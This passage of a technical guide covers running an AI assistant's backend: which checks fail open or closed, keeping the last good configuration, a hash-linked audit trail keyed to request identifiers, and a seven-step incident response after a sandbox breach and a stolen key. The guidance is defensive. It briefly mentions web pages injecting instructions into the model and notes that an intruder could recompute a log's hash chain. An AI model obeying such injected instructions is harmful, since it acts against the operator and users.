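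Failing open is more reasonable for Google, because it can usually bill a known customer afterwards, while the assistant's free users have given only an email address. LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices* describes a setting that lets requests through when the gateway can't reach its database, but warns operators to use it only on a private network. The gateway gives those requests a restricted identity, and it still refuses a request if the database responds but the query fails.

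A third option is to keep using the last version that worked. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two global outages, the first lasting about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare has since made its systems keep the old configuration, where possible, if they can't read a new one. It calls this "fail stale" and chooses between failing open and closed only when no old version is available. The assistant can do this with price lists but not with lists of revoked tokens, because an old list could be missing a stolen token that has since been revoked, and the thief could use it again.

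| What breaks | What the backend should do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Login records or ownership checks | Refuse all requests | Everything |
| Identity provider | Refuse new logins and honour existing ones until they expire | Access, if they are logged out |
| Calendar permissions or approvals | Refuse calendar calls | The calendar |
| Sandbox network policy | Start no new sandboxes | Python analysis |
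| Quota balances | Refuse new model calls | New answers, though they can read old chats |
| Price list | Use the last good version | Nothing |
| Chart thumbnails | Leave them out | Previews |

Each system that must work before the backend accepts a request reduces availability. A database that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and the assistant would lose about 2,200 sessions in that time. If the backend depended on five such systems that failed independently, it would be down for about 44 hours a year. The assistant keeps its login records, message histories and balances in one database, so letting the quota check fail open would barely improve availability.

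If an operator keeps balances in a separate store, letting users spend a small emergency budget while that store is down could be worth the risk, because the provider's rate limits would still contain the loss. The ownership check should never fail open, because no cap can limit what strangers read while it is off.

A check that responds slowly can cause more trouble than one that fails outright. LiteLLM gives the example of 100 gateway servers that each wait 30 seconds for Redis and then all query the main database, which fails under the extra load. To prevent this, LiteLLM uses a circuit breaker that stops calling Redis after five consecutive failures and tries again a minute later. While the breaker is open, the assistant's backend should apply the rules in the table rather than skip the check.

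### An audit trail with one identifier

To investigate a failure, the operator needs to trace a charge or a blocked connection to the user and the model call that led to it. If every record includes the question's request identifier, the operator can start from any record and find the others for that question.

| Record | Its own identifier | What it adds to request `r_58b0` |
|---|---|---|
| Question | None | User 1182, session `s_7f3a91` and the time |
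| Model call | `msg_7d20` | The model, token counts and a fingerprint of the prompt |
| Tool call | `t_04` | The tool, the permission decision and a fingerprint of the arguments |
| Sandbox | `b_3e` | The image version, exit status and blocked connections |
| Charge | `e_91c4` | The reserved and actual cost |

If another company complains about traffic from the operator's network, the operator can use the firewall log to identify the sandbox, then use the request identifier in the sandbox's record to identify the user. The operator should test this before launch by choosing ten charges at random and tracing each back to the question that produced it.

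The backend should write the tool-call record before it runs the tool, so that a crash during the call still leaves a record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a question takes a minute to answer.

A log becomes tamper-evident if each record contains a hash of the previous one, because changing an old record then breaks every later link. An intruder who controls the log server could still recompute the whole chain. To detect that, the operator can copy the latest hash every minute to an account that the server can't change.

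*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends such hash-linked records at eight points where information moves through an agent, including when its software shortens the history. Investigators struggle to reconstruct these steps from ordinary logs. The paper cites a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems where the best of three early methods found the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but recording the steps is safer than having a model guess later which one was responsible.

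A complete log of prompts and replies would make investigations easier, but it would also hold every user's spreadsheets and meetings. Such a store can leak, as METR's second incident shows. In May 2026 its public transcript viewer exposed a way to query a database, and a bug could have given outsiders access to unpublished transcripts. METR had also accidentally put some sensitive model data in that database. It found no sign that attackers had obtained any of it.

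The assistant's audit trail should hold identifiers, counts and fingerprints, with the conversation text in a separate store. When a user deletes a chat, the backend can then delete the text and leave the chain of audit records intact. The fingerprints should use a secret key, because with an ordinary hash anyone could recover a short value, such as a salary, by hashing guesses until one matches. Staff who need to read a conversation should have to give a reason, and the system should log each access.

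This makes some attacks harder to investigate. If a web page injected instructions, the operator can use a fingerprint to confirm which page the model received only if someone still has a copy. The operator could keep tool results for 30 days and the audit records for a year. Two weeks would be too short, because a theft as long as METR's would still be going on when the evidence of how it began was deleted. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves stronger privacy methods for sensitive logs to future research, so for now the operator has to rely mostly on access rules and deletion.

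### Responding to an incident

Suppose an alarm reports calls that the backend never recorded, and the firewall log shows that a sandbox reached an address it should not have. The operator can respond in this order:

1. Stop new work. The backend checks a shutdown setting before every model call and tool call. The setting can turn off one tool, all anonymous visitors or the whole assistant.
2. Revoke the provider key and every other credential on the affected machines, including ones that nobody has seen the attacker use. If the calendar broker is affected, revoke the users' calendar tokens too.
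3. Freeze the affected sandboxes by pausing them, cutting off their network access and saving their memory and disks. The operator must first exempt them from the cleanup program, which would otherwise delete them when they reach their maximum age.
4. Copy the saved sandboxes and the logs to storage that the affected systems can't change. Record who made each copy and when.
5. Correct the charges. The shutdown will have interrupted some calls between reservation and settlement. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes releasing the reservation if the call certainly never started and charging the full amount if the outcome is unclear. As with failed calls, unclear amounts can go to the service's budget instead of the user's.
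6. Notify the users whose data or accounts the attacker could have reached, with a list of actions the assistant took in their name. Legal deadlines for telling users and regulators vary, so the operator should look them up before launch.
7. Restore the service in stages, first for staff and then for a small share of users. Text answers can return first, followed by Python, the web fetcher and the calendar. Rerun the acceptance tests before each stage.

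METR's second incident shows why the last step needs a test for the flaw itself. METR shut down nearly all its public services after a warning that hackers were targeting it. A few days later, it put the flawed database endpoint back online without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher reported. The attackers didn't try the endpoint again.

Investigators may want to leave an intruder active to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues advise weighing that against the need to recover quickly. If the intruder has stolen a provider key, the operator should revoke it first, because each hour of watching would cost $1,715 at the Gemini thief's rate. Okta reports that some AI providers act on their own, logging affected users out and removing their payment cards, so the operator should contact the provider early to avoid losing legitimate access.

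Responders need a way in that doesn't depend on the broken system. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock out the engineers trying to repair it. The company built backup authorization for 18 key services and tested its emergency procedures with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. For the assistant, two people could hold separate hardware passkeys for the cloud and provider accounts, along with an offline copy of the steps above. They should practise every few months and measure the time from the alarm until the provider refuses the old key. If that takes three hours instead of the one assumed in the loss table, a theft at the Gemini rate would cost about $6,900 even with an hourly alarm.
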